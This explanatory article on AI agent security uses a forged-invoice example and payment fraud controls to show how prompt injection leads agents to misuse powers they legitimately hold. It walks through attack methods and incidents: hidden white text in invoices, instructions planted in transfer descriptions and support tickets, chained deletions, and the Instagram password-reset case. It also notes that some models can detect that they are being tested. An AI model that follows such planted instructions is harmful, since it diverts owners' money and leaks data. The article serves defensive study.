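# Harmful actions within an AI agent's permissions, and what payment fraud controls can teach

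## How can an agent do harm without exceeding its permissions?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses software to do tasks on someone's behalf, such as paying bills, answering email, editing files or updating records. The people who deploy an agent use permissions to limit what it can do, much as they would for a new employee. Permissions work well against actions the owner has ruled out, but they help much less when someone deceives an agent into misusing a power its owner meant it to have, for example by getting it to pay a real invoice into a fraudster's account. Banks face the same problem because fraudsters routinely trick customers into sending payments themselves, and banks have tried many ways to stop those payments.

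### Agents, tools and prompt injection

Most agents run on a large language model (LLM), which by itself only produces text. Developers connect the model to data sources, memory and tools, according to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six national cyber security agencies. A tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that sends an email or makes a payment. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) breaks a call into steps. The model receives a description of each available tool, then writes a structured request that names a tool and gives details such as an amount and an account number. Ordinary software carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which uses it to choose the next step. Because the software makes the payment, not the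 model, permissions can be checked after the request and before any money moves.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization settles whether the rules allow the requested action. For agents, authorization usually takes the form of capability gating, which means deciding in advance which tools, targets and amounts an agent may use. For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of three toolkits for building agents (LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit). All three let a developer choose which tools or actions an agent gets, but none, by default, compared the actual values in each call with a policy before executing it. A format check will reject a malformed account number, but it won't usually catch an attacker's, because that number is usually correctly formatted.

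Prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. David C's 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the candidate. The trick can work because the model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts the text that should come next. Programmers fixed a similar weakness in databases with a way of submitting data that the database can never execute as a command, but language models have no equivalent.

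Training has made prompt injection harder. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed on only about 0.05% of a set of direct attacks typed into a chat, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). Attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI compared prompt injection to scams against people and thought it unlikely ever to be fully "solved".

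### The confused deputy

The problem is older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and could name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how customers used the programming language and stored them in STAT, a file in the system directory SYSX. Tymshare therefore gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. That directory also held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL.

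A customer learned the name of the billing file, BILL, and gave it to the compiler as the destination for the debugging output. When the compiler asked to open BILL for writing, the operating system confirmed that the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX and opened the file. The debugging output then replaced the billing records.

Each check was correct but too narrow. The customer was allowed to run the compiler and choose an output file, and the compiler was allowed to write in SYSX. The customer was not allowed to write there, but no check tested whose authority the compiler was using when it did. Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters" and had no way to keep their authority separate. In the sense that computer security took from this story, a confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that someone tricks into using that authority for their own ends.

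Hardy found the obvious fixes inadequate. A rule against the name BILL would leave other sensitive files exposed, and a rule against all of SYSX would block people who had legitimate access to it. Tymshare added a command that let a program declare which of its two authorities it was using, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's own solution was the "capability", a token that both identifies a file and grants the right to write to it. (Capability gating uses the word more loosely.) A customer must give the compiler a token for the output file, and a customer with no right to write to BILL has no token for it.

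Hardy's remedy only partly fits an agent. *Silent Egress* (2026), a study of web pages that induce agents to leak data, explains that the compiler was confused about whose authority it was using, whereas an agent is confused about what its owner wanted. An agent that pays invoices may act for only one owner, with valid authority, and still be wrong about which account belongs to the supplier. A token granting the right to pay invoices would not correct that error. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and argues that designers can lower the risk and limit the damage but should not expect to eliminate the problem.

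### A fraudulent invoice, step by step

Arzu Abbasova describes a simple case in *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank. A very small business lets an agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. A fraudster emails the business an invoice containing a hidden instruction to pay into a different bank account, and the agent follows it. The owner has not clicked on anything malicious or looked at the payment.

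The case is hypothetical, and a few invented details make it easier to follow. Suppose the business owes a supplier £640.

1. The owner connects the agent to the company mailbox and bank account and sets the £1,000 limit.
2. The fraudster sends an invoice for £640 in the supplier's name. A line in white letters on a white background gives a new account number and tells the reader to use it.
3. The agent extracts the text of the invoice. Extraction discards the color, so the hidden line reaches the model looking like every other line.
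4. The model writes a payment request: £640, the new account number, the supplier's name as the reference.
5. The payment software applies its checks and sends the money.

| Check | What the software compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | The agent's credential with the one the owner issued | Match |
| Tool permission | The payment tool with the list of tools the agent may use | Allowed |
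| Amount limit | £640 with £1,000 | Under the limit |
| Format | The new account number with the standard pattern | Valid |
| Purchase record | The invoice with an outstanding debt to this supplier | Match |

Everything in the table is true. The only false item is the link between the supplier and the account number, which none of these rules covers. The log will show an authorized agent paying a debt of the right size, so the owner may not discover the fraud until the supplier asks for its money. The owner could add a list of approved accounts, but that would also stop payments to suppliers who really have changed banks.

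*AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defenses against prompt injection, includes almost the same situation. A user asks an agent to pay a December bill, and text inside the bill directs the money to an attacker's account. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), people trying to deceive models by hand repeatedly used a short, plausible invoice with the malicious request added at the bottom. This worked in some tests on Claude Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, although more elaborate messages that imitated authority often failed on it.

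A fraudster could also leave out the instruction and openly state that the supplier has changed banks. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) makes a general argument from cases like this. Its example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The agent should act on the approval if it is real, but the email can look exactly the same if the sender made it up. A fixed rule that rejects such claims will block some honest requests, and one that accepts them will let some attacks through. The argument is informal, and it assumes that the agent cannot establish the truth when it decides. A phone call to the supplier, on a number the business already had, would supply the missing evidence. This is an out-of-band check, meaning confirmation through a channel that the suspected attacker does not control.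 The argument is therefore weaker against controls that look beyond the message than against rules that examine only the message.

### Stolen powers, surplus powers and needed powers

Writers on agent security use "confused deputy" for several failures that call for different remedies.

An agent may gain a power that its owner never gave it, which security engineers call privilege escalation. If the invoice led the agent to find an administrator's password and use it to pay out £20,000, the payment would break the £1,000 rule. The solution is to enforce the rule somewhere the model cannot alter it.

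An agent may also have a permission that its task does not need. Quarkslab, a security company, built a demonstration medical assistant whose record-fetching tool accepted any patient number. A patient who asked for someone else's history received it. The developers then told the model to fetch only the logged-in patient's records. That stopped the direct request, but a hidden comment in a web page still made the assistant leak the other patient's data. The lasting fix was a check, outside the model's control, that the requested patient number matched the login session. The assistant could still do its job, which never required access to other patients' records. The Australian Signals Directorate guidance describes similar cases, including a calendar assistant that can read everyone's meetings.

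The invoice agent misuses a power that its task needs, because it cannot pay invoices without the ability to make payments. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) describe this failure in *Delegation Without Trust*: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." They work for VotalAI, a company that sells controls for agents, and they propose that an agent must be unable to exceed its delegated authority even when an attacker fully controls its output. They built a program that checks every tool call against that authority. In a simulated environment with 8,100 possible actions, it cut the number that a compromised agent could reach from all of them to an average of 1.5.

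That is a large reduction in surplus powers. But if one of the remaining actions is "pay an invoice under £1,000", the payment to the fraudster still fully meets the standard. Dantuluri and Sundi report that their program also blocked a confused-deputy attack. This kind of check can block misuse that falls outside the delegated task, but not misuse that is the delegated task with one wrong detail. OWASP (2025), a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, likewise lists misuse of legitimate tools separately from abuse of identity and privilege.

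Within-permission harm is harm done by an action that every permission rule in force allows. If the agent misuses a power it doesn't need, the owner can tighten the rules and lose nothing. Misuse of a power the agent does need is harder to deal with, and banks' experience is relevant to this problem.

### Wrong target, excessive scope, harmful sequence

The £640 payment has the right amount and purpose but the wrong recipient. The same mistake can happen with an email, a shared document or a shipment.

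Sometimes the agent acts on the right target but goes too far. If the sender is a dishonest supplier, the hidden text might give the supplier's real account but raise the sum from £640 to £990, which is still under the limit. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent that installs security patches and has broad permission to write files. An insider asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes records that investigators might need. This is a borderline case of surplus power, since the owner could remove the agent's access to the logs. An agent whose job is to delete old logs needs that access, so a clearer example is someone persuading it to delete last week's logs.

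Harm can also come from a series of steps that are each acceptable. In an example from *STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), an attacker talks to an agent as a user would, without planting any text. The attacker asks the agent to compress an important document into an archive, then to delete the original as a duplicate, then to free disk space by deleting all archives. Carrying out the last request destroys the only remaining copy. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalog of threats to agents that use tools, includes a shorter chain, in which a permitted database query and a permitted email together send confidential records to an outsider.

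The invoice fraud could also take this form. On Monday the agent updates the supplier's bank details in the accounts, as a bookkeeper might. On Friday it pays the invoice to the account on file. A fraudster could also split £5,000 into six invoices, each below the limit. According to Surapani and colleagues, one of the main unresolved gaps in agent authorization is the lack of limits on the combined effect of many separate actions.

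### The same fraud with a human victim

In authorised push payment (APP) fraud, a criminal deceives an account holder into sending a payment to the wrong account. The real customer orders the payment, so it passes all the bank's checks on identity and authority.

Banks distinguish authorised fraud from unauthorised fraud, in which the account holder never approved the payment, as when a thief uses a stolen card. An agent that steals a credential resembles the card thief, while one that pays a forged invoice resembles a bookkeeper who believes the invoice is real. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that, in the company's experience, the most effective real attacks on agents increasingly resemble the manipulation of people. It compares an agent to a customer service worker who can grant refunds and whom some customers will certainly mislead, and advises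 developers to ask what controls a human in that position should have.

Evidence on payment fraud controls comes from real losses, whereas benchmarks for agents count attacks that researchers staged. UK losses to APP fraud came to £576.4 million in 2025, according to FStech's *UK fraud losses rise to £1.28bn despite reforms*. Victims have a reason to report their losses, because banks and other payment service providers have had to reimburse eligible claims since October 2024. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) counted about 438,300 claims in the first 18 months. An independent evaluation it published found that the UK's policies on APP fraud brought net benefits in their first year, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by 73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026). It is unclear whether the UK's reimbursement rules would cover a deceived agent, since they refer to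 deceiving a consumer.

In British fraud figures, the human version of the invoice example has its own category, "invoice and mandate scams". Losses from these scams fell to a record low in 2025, and UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) credits investment in prevention and customer education. UK Finance is the banks' trade body, and the fall alone doesn't show what caused it. Losses from purchase, investment and romance scams reached record highs in the same year, so some of the improvement may be displacement, meaning fraud moving from a protected route to a less protected one.

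## What attacks of this kind have occurred, and how often do they succeed?

Most evidence on deceived agents comes from researchers who attacked a system to show that it was possible, and from AI companies' tests of their own models. But an attack on Instagram accounts in spring 2026 affected real people, and Instagram's owner, Meta, had to report how many.

### Meta's account recovery assistant

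Instagram had an AI support tool, High Touch Support, that could email a password reset link on request to users who were locked out of their accounts. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, reports that people requested links for accounts they did not own and gave their own email addresses. Other software should have compared each address with the one on the account and rejected the request, but a bug prevented this and the link went out. Whoever received it could set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

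The breach affected 20,225 people, according to the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). It began on April 17 and Meta discovered it on May 31, an average of about 460 accounts a day. The true number may be lower, since Meta called its count for Nebraska an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the real owners. The intruders could have read private messages, birth dates and contact details, but Meta did not know what, if anything, they had looked at. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images briefly appeared on the accounts of the Obama White House and a senior figure in the US Space Force after instructions for the trick began circulating on Telegram.

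Descriptions of the attack differ over what failed. Whittaker (2026), in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, writes that hackers repeatedly tricked the chatbot. Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the fault lay in separate code. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that the assistant carried out a series of valid, permitted operations, and that a human support worker would have sensed something wrong and refused. The claim about a human worker is speculative, and Meta had evidently meant software, not a person, to make the check.

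Stack Overflow and Meta do agree that the fix belongs outside the conversation, where persuasion cannot affect it. Stack Overflow's sample code requires the person asking to be logged in as the account's owner, which someone who is locked out cannot be. Meta instead planned to send links only to an address already on the account. That would have stopped this attack with few drawbacks, much like the patient-number check in Quarkslab's medical assistant. But it does not help a user who has also lost access to the old email address, and a tool that helps such users must sometimes accept a new address from someone it cannot identify.

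### A two-cent transfer to a bunq customer

A bank's assistant can do harm without moving any money. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. The assistant could look up a customer's transactions and answer questions about them. Whoever sends a transfer writes its description, so the testers sent a customer account €0.02 and put instructions for the model in the description field. When the customer asked to see recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description, followed the instructions, and showed the customer a fake request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

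This was a controlled demonstration in which no customer lost anything, and bunq has since fixed the weakness. The bank's existing filters can catch crude prompt injection attempts with high confidence, but they missed this text because, by itself, it looked like ordinary transaction data.

Limits on tools and amounts would not have helped, because the assistant read records it was supposed to read and replied to the right customer. The harm was in the wording of the reply. A real attack would also have had to persuade the customer to believe the message and act on it. Vissers and Van hamme discussed remedies with the bank, including restricting links in the assistant's replies and keeping transaction descriptions away from the model when a question does not require them. Their employer, Blue41, sells security for AI systems, so the write-up also serves as advertising, but Blue41 and bunq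 did test the fix together.

### Secrets copied into a support ticket

Support agents read messages from strangers and can often look up internal records, which makes them popular targets for security researchers. In 2025 a group called General Analysis demonstrated an attack on a database hosted by the company Supabase. According to the programmer Simon Willison, a developer asks Cursor, a coding assistant, to list the latest support tickets. One ticket contains instructions for the assistant to read a table of access tokens, which work like passwords for software, and copy them into the ticket, where the person who filed it can read them. The database had rules about which records each user could see, but they did not apply to the account the assistant was using.

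Supabase responded in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that no customer had reported a leak of this kind. It had tried surrounding retrieved data with warnings telling the model not to obey commands inside it, which reduced the risk but did not remove it. The company now advises developers never to connect an agent directly to live data. That advice suits a developer testing an app, but a business that wants an agent to pay its current invoices has to give the agent access to live data.

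Park's *Pwning Agentic AI Part I* describes a similar case in which a support agent posts a company's tokens in a public comment thread using only its approved tools and privileges. But *Pwning Agentic AI Part II*, by the security company TrendAI, explains that TrendAI had simulated the whole setup and that the agent's connection to the database was supposed to be read-only. The planted text exploited a known bug to write to the database anyway. Unlike the agent in the Supabase demonstration, this one therefore had to get past a rule that was meant to stop it.

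Both demonstrations show how data can leave through an approved destination. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, a security company's guide to confused-deputy attacks, recommends network controls that let an agent connect only to approved destinations. These controls would stop an agent from sending tokens to a stranger's server, but a support agent could still leak them in support tickets, which it has to be able to write. Email has the same problem. Bishop Fox describes a 2024 case in which an agent monitoring a mailing list replied to a malicious message with confidential data. In another case, from June 2025, a crafted email led Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, to retrieve and leak confidential information. Bishop Fox does not name any victims or give losses for either case.

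TrendAI also tested an attack that required no bug. An agent read new support tickets on a schedule and set a priority for each one, in a database that it could both read and change. The researchers filed a ticket with hidden instructions. The agent encrypted the email address of every customer in the database, which in a real company would have broken logins and password resets, and then set the ticket's priority as usual. An operator would have seen only a reassuring final sentence. The researchers needed seven versions of the attack, written with help from ChatGPT, to get one that worked reliably on an agent running GPT-4o, a model from 2024. They later reproduced it on two other agent systems. The agent only needed to change ticket priorities, so denying it permission to change the customer table would have prevented the damage.

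### Success rates for recent models

The success rate of about 0.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol covers only direct attacks. Indirect attacks reach the agent through material it reads, such as a fraudulent invoice. TechRepublic gives their average success rate against Sol as 3.77%, about 75 times the direct rate. For two other versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, it gives 3.32% and 2.94%.

These are shares of individual attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the chance that a given business will suffer a breach. OpenAI produced the direct attacks with GPT-Red, a model it had trained through self-play to attack other models, so the attacker had already learned what tends to work. The averages do not show how much an attacker could gain by watching one attempt fail and revising the next.

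Anthropic's tests of coding agents include an attacker that adapts. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing the system card for Claude Fable 5 (the testing report its developer published with the model), gives a success rate of 0.41%, compared with 2.09% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.8. The attacker had 200 attempts at each scenario, so if the percentage is the share of all attempts that worked, a persistent attacker still has a fair chance of breaking a given scenario. The result is far stronger if the percentage is the share of scenarios that broke at any point in the 200 attempts.

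Researchers also disagree about whether this generation of models resists prompt injection better than earlier ones. Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, Fable and Mythos, with stricter safeguards on Fable. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a prompt injection benchmark run by an outside company, Gray Swan. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic disclosed this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both claims can be true, because a model can improve on one benchmark and do worse on another. Anthropic's own summary places Mythos 5 between two earlier models on coding and computer-use safety.

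Later releases seem to have improved, at least in their developers' tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer unauthorized transactions in tests. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) reports results similar to or better than those of Claude Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it includes. Anthropic has since released Fable 5.2, in November, so the 0.41% figure is not for its newest model.

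These percentages do not show how many attacks used a tool the task did not need, so an owner cannot tell how many of the failures narrower permissions would prevent.

In TrendAI's widest test, researchers hid text in an image of a passport and submitted it to agents that extract data from customers' identity documents, aiming to make the agents leak other customers' records. The test covered 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, and according to Park, the attack fully or partly succeeded against models from nearly every vendor. An attacker needs only one wording that works, so the result is better evidence of how widespread the weakness is than of how often an ordinary attempt succeeds.

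### What a low rate means over many attempts

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the outcome of one attempt has no effect on the others. An attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so *n* attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The chance reaches 50% after 69 attempts.

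| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 3.77% | 32% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reported on tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026 that Anthropic has since replaced. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts had been independent, eight of them would have raised the success rate to about 79%. Instead, the rate was 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with extra safeguards. This is probably because some situations are easy to exploit and others are very hard, so an attacker who has failed many times is probably facing a hard one. The formula for independent attempts can therefore overstate the danger to a single target, but it can also understate it if the attacker learns enough from each failure to improve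 the next attempt.

Independence matters less to a fraudster with many targets. Suppose a fraudster emails a false £640 invoice to 10,000 businesses whose agents each have a 1% chance of paying it. On average 100 of them pay, for a total of £64,000, whether or not the outcomes are linked. Links do affect how much the number of payments varies around that average. If most of the businesses use the same model, the invoice may fail nearly everywhere or succeed against thousands at once.

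Attempts can be very cheap. At two cents each, 100 transfers like the one to the bunq customer would cost €2. But TrendAI points out that every failed version of an attack may alert the defenders, and a bank that notices a run of strange transfers can block the sender. How much this helps depends on how closely anyone is monitoring. Meta's tool, for example, sent reset links to the wrong addresses for about six weeks before the company discovered the problem.

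### Gaps in the record

Estimating losses from these success rates requires knowing the base rate, the share of all actions that are fraudulent or manipulated. For example, an agent might handle 10,000 invoices a month and pay 1% of the malicious ones. If one invoice in 1,000 is malicious, the agent pays about one malicious invoice every ten months. If one in ten is malicious, it pays about ten a month. The developers' tests don't measure the base rate, because the researchers decide how many attacks to send.

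Known incidents are also a poor guide to the base rate. Meta's count became public through notices to state attorneys general about exposed personal data. A small business that loses £640 may tell only its bank, or may mistake the loss for a clerical error. Supabase could truthfully write that no customer had reported a leak even if leaks had occurred, because customers can report only the leaks they discover.

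Published demonstrations have the opposite bias. Researchers have little reason to write up failed attacks, and several of those who write up successful ones sell protection against them. Developers have a commercial interest in low success rates. Even an honest test may not predict how a model behaves in use, since some models can detect that they are being tested. Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

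## How much can narrower permissions prevent?

A harmful action may fall within an agent's permissions only because the rules were too loose. TrendAI's support agent, for example, had access to a customer table that its job did not require. Capability security, the tradition Hardy's paper belongs to, aims to give a program exactly the authority its current job requires. Its supporters can fairly argue that many apparent failures of permissions happen because people did not use permissions to limit access.

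Two cryptocurrency losses support this view. According to *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), an attacker got the chatbot Grok to decode a Morse code message and pass the hidden instruction to Bankrbot, a bot with direct access to a crypto wallet. Bankrbot sent the attacker tokens worth about $150,000. A stranger asked another agent, Lobstar Wilde, for about $320, and it sent its entire holding, which its operator estimated was worth about $450,000. A cap of $1,000 per payment would have stopped both transfers, and software can apply a cap without working out whether anyone deceived the agent.

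Training can make a model unlikely to obey an attacker, but how unlikely depends on the model, the attack and the number of attempts. If separate software enforces a rule of this kind, the worst outcome is the worst action that the rule allows, even if the model obeys every attacker.

### Giving an agent only the tools its task needs

The simplest way to narrow an agent's permissions is to remove tools. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested an early version of this in *AgentDojo*, a benchmark that places an agent in simulated workplaces, including an online bank. It combines 97 ordinary tasks with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. GPT-4o chose the tools for each task before it read any outside material, and lost access to the rest. If a user wanted a summary of recent emails, for example, the agent kept the tool for reading email but not the one for sending it. Attacks succeeded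 in 7.5% of cases, compared with 47.7% for a standard attack on GPT-4o with no added defense.

The filter worked well because many of the tasks only involved reading, whereas the attacker needed to send or change something. But in 17% of the test cases, the tools needed for the task were also enough for the attack. The invoice agent's payment tool is an example. Filtering also fails when the agent cannot choose its tools in advance because the result of one step determines the next. And if an agent keeps its memory between tasks, planted text could tell it to wait for a task that comes with the tools the attack needs.

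GPT-4o is now an old model, and AgentDojo has proved easy for some defenses. *AgentDyn* (2026) uses more open-ended tasks that change as the agent works. The best of the five defenses it compared completed about 80% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, but only 53.4% of AgentDyn's. Most of the defenses built on GPT-4o let very few attacks through but also blocked a lot of legitimate work.

A more recent method finds unnecessary tools by experiment. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, run an agent in a simulated environment, take away a tool, and measure how often the agent still completes the task:

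necessity of a tool = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

In one example, an agent with 47 tools had to find a failed software release in the logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut its success rate from 93% to 5%. Removing the command line made no measurable difference, although the agent had used it in 31% of runs to search the logs. Without it, the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage. A system that granted permissions based on past use would have kept the command line, which is one of the most dangerous tools an agent can have.

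Nobody can test every combination of 47 tools, so Luo and colleagues train a second model to predict the results of untried combinations, then group similar tasks into roles that share a set of tools. Across 325 tasks from three benchmarks, the average number of tools fell from 45.7 to 9.9, and task success only from 79.4% to 78.2%. In 486 of AgentDojo's attack cases, the share in which the agent carried out at least one high-risk action fell from 58.2% to 6.1%. The remaining failures were mostly in tasks that required permission to change or send something. The experiments used older models and simulated tools, whose outputs vary less than those of real ones.

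Owners should not rely on agents to choose the narrower tool. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models 544 tasks, each with three narrow tools and three broad ones, any of which could do the job. Six models used a broad tool in more than 30% of tasks. GPT-5.2 did so in fewer than 10%, but it was more likely to use a broad tool after temporary failures such as connection errors. It started with a broad tool in five tasks, switched to a broad tool after trying one narrow tool in 13 tasks, and switched after trying two narrow tools in 35.

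### Limits on amounts, recipients and rates

An agent's owner can give it a payment tool and still restrict the arguments, which are the values the agent fills in when it calls the tool. These limits cover how much the agent may send, to whom, and how often.

In *NOMOS* (2026), software converts a written policy into checks on each tool call. One rule for AgentDojo's bank allows a payment only if the user named the recipient or the account has paid that recipient before. In one test, a bill contained a forged message from the user asking for a transfer to an attacker. The agent tried to make the transfer, and the rule blocked it. The rule also blocked a $0 transfer whose subject line contained the user's private data, because the recipient was unknown. But if one fraudulent payment gets through, the fraudster's account will be in the payment history, and the rule will allow later payments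 to it.

How well such checks work depends on their details. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared four sets of fixed rules on 33 attack variants. Some variants added a second recipient to an email or used a web address that resembled an approved one. A list of allowed tools let 27 of the 33 through, and simple checks on arguments let 18 through. More careful versions of the same checks let six through. The fourth set, which allowed only the actions the user's request authorized and prohibited sending out confidential data, let one through.

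They then ran two small language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, as agents on 13 tasks. Each model faced 156 attacks under each defense.

| Defense | Successful attacks (1.5B / 7B) | Honest tasks completed (1.5B / 7B) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% / 86% | 50% / 99% |
| Warning in the prompt | 65% / 55% | 59% / 100% |
| Marked outside data and a model that looks for attacks | 10% / 0% | 37% / 100% |
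| List of allowed tools | 42% / 67% | 78% / 99% |
| Careful argument checks | 9% / 22% | 68% / 95% |
| Permissions for the specific request | 1% / 8% | 71% / 99% |

Under the narrowest permissions, the models still tried to carry out the attack in 64% and 84% of cases, but the software blocked nearly all attempts. The smaller model also completed more legitimate tasks than with no defense, because the rules stopped some of its mistakes.

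All 14 attacks that got past the narrowest permissions occurred in one task, which required the agent to write a report on pressure readings. The agent was allowed to write the report, and the attacker got it to write something false. Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that more argument checking cannot eliminate this kind of failure.

The model that looked for attacks stopped every attack on the larger agent, while the narrowest permissions missed some, so the results do not show that fixed rules always beat models. But the attacks were fixed in advance rather than adapted to get past the detector. The scoring also favored the permissions, because it used the list of actions they allowed to decide whether an attack had succeeded, and an owner writing rules for a real business has no such list.

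Fixed checks can also catch errors when there is no attacker. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) studied agents that broke their company's policies, for example by cancelling a protected booking. For one inexpensive agent, 78% of failures produced no error message. Comparing each proposed change with the policy and the current records prevented a known class of these mistakes, but added little where the tools already made similar checks.

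### Four rules for the invoice agent

Suppose the business in the invoice example has grown, and its agent now makes up to thirty payments a day. The owner considers four rules: the existing £1,000 cap on each payment, a ban on paying anyone who is not already a supplier, locked bank details, and a daily total of £10,000. With locked details, the agent can pay a supplier only into the account in the company's records and cannot edit those records.

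| Rule | What it stops | Loss that remains | Honest work it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 cap | One large theft, such as £20,000 | Up to £30,000 a day | A real invoice for £1,200 |
| Existing suppliers only | Invoices from invented companies | Up to £30,000 a day, through invoices in a real supplier's name | The first invoice from every new supplier |
| Locked bank details | Payments to an account the fraudster supplies | Inflated or duplicate invoices from real suppliers, and any false account already in the records | Payments to suppliers who have changed banks |
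| £10,000 daily total | Losses above £10,000 in one day | Up to £10,000 every day until someone notices | Genuine bills above the total, for instance at the end of the month |

The first two rows assume that the £1,000 cap stays in place. The cap limits only the size of each payment, so thirty fraudulent payments just under it would cost the business almost £30,000 in a day. It also wouldn't stop the original £640 fraud.

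A ban on new suppliers doesn't stop the £640 fraud either, because the forged invoice names a supplier the business already pays. The fraudster changed where the money goes, which the rule doesn't check.

Locked bank details stop a false account number on an invoice from diverting a payment. The payment software ignores the number on the invoice and sends the £640 to the real supplier. The lock also stops the agent from changing the supplier's bank details on Monday and paying the new account on Friday. A dishonest supplier can still charge £990 instead of £640 unless the business also compares each invoice with an agreed price, though the business would at least know who received the extra £350.

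Of the four rules, this one prevents the most fraud, but someone still has to update the records when a supplier changes banks. A fraudster who cannot deceive the agent can write to that person instead, so the rule is only as reliable as the procedure for updating the records. Human approval of these changes has its own weaknesses.

The daily total is the only rule of the four that addresses many small thefts. It limits the loss to the daily total multiplied by the number of days before anyone notices. A total of £10,000 a day allows a loss of up to £200,000 if nobody notices for twenty working days. Fraudulent payments also use up the allowance, so real suppliers may have to wait for their money. *ActWithin* (2026) develops a similar bound for batches of payments that a business delegates. The bound covers the sums paid out but not other costs.

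With all four rules in place, the forged invoice fails, and the most anyone can take in a day is two thirds lower than with the cap alone. But somebody has to handle every new supplier, every change of bank and every large bill.

### Tracking where data came from

Locked bank details work because the account number comes from a record the fraudster cannot change. CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), a design Google DeepMind published in 2025, extends this idea to every value an agent handles. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL works, and the steps below apply it to the invoice.

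1. The owner asks the agent to pay today's invoice from the supplier. A language model reads this request, but not the invoice, and writes a short program: open the invoice, find the amount and account number, make the payment.
2. A second model reads the invoice. It has no tools, and can only return the amount and the account number in a fixed format.
3. The software that runs the program attaches a tag to each value, recording where it came from and who may read it.
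4. Before making the payment, the software applies a policy, which is a small piece of code that examines the tool, the values and their tags, and either allows the call or blocks it.

Text hidden in the invoice cannot add a step to the program, because the model that writes the program never reads that text. At most, it can change a value, such as the account number. That value carries a tag showing that it came from the invoice, so a policy can block any payment if an outsider supplied the recipient.

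CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with provable security, according to Aljumaily and colleagues, while an undefended system completed 84%. The proof concerns the flow of information. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains that, in a model of such systems, changing untrusted data cannot alter any value labeled as trusted. This holds however persuasive the planted text is, but the labels do not establish whether a value is true.

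CaMeL's software also falls somewhat short of this ideal. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to groups of agents, reports that the software can miss indirect influences and leave a value labelled as trusted when it depends on an untrusted condition. Untrusted data can also determine which branch of a program runs. If the program pays overdue invoices immediately and the others on Friday, a false due date could trigger a payment today.

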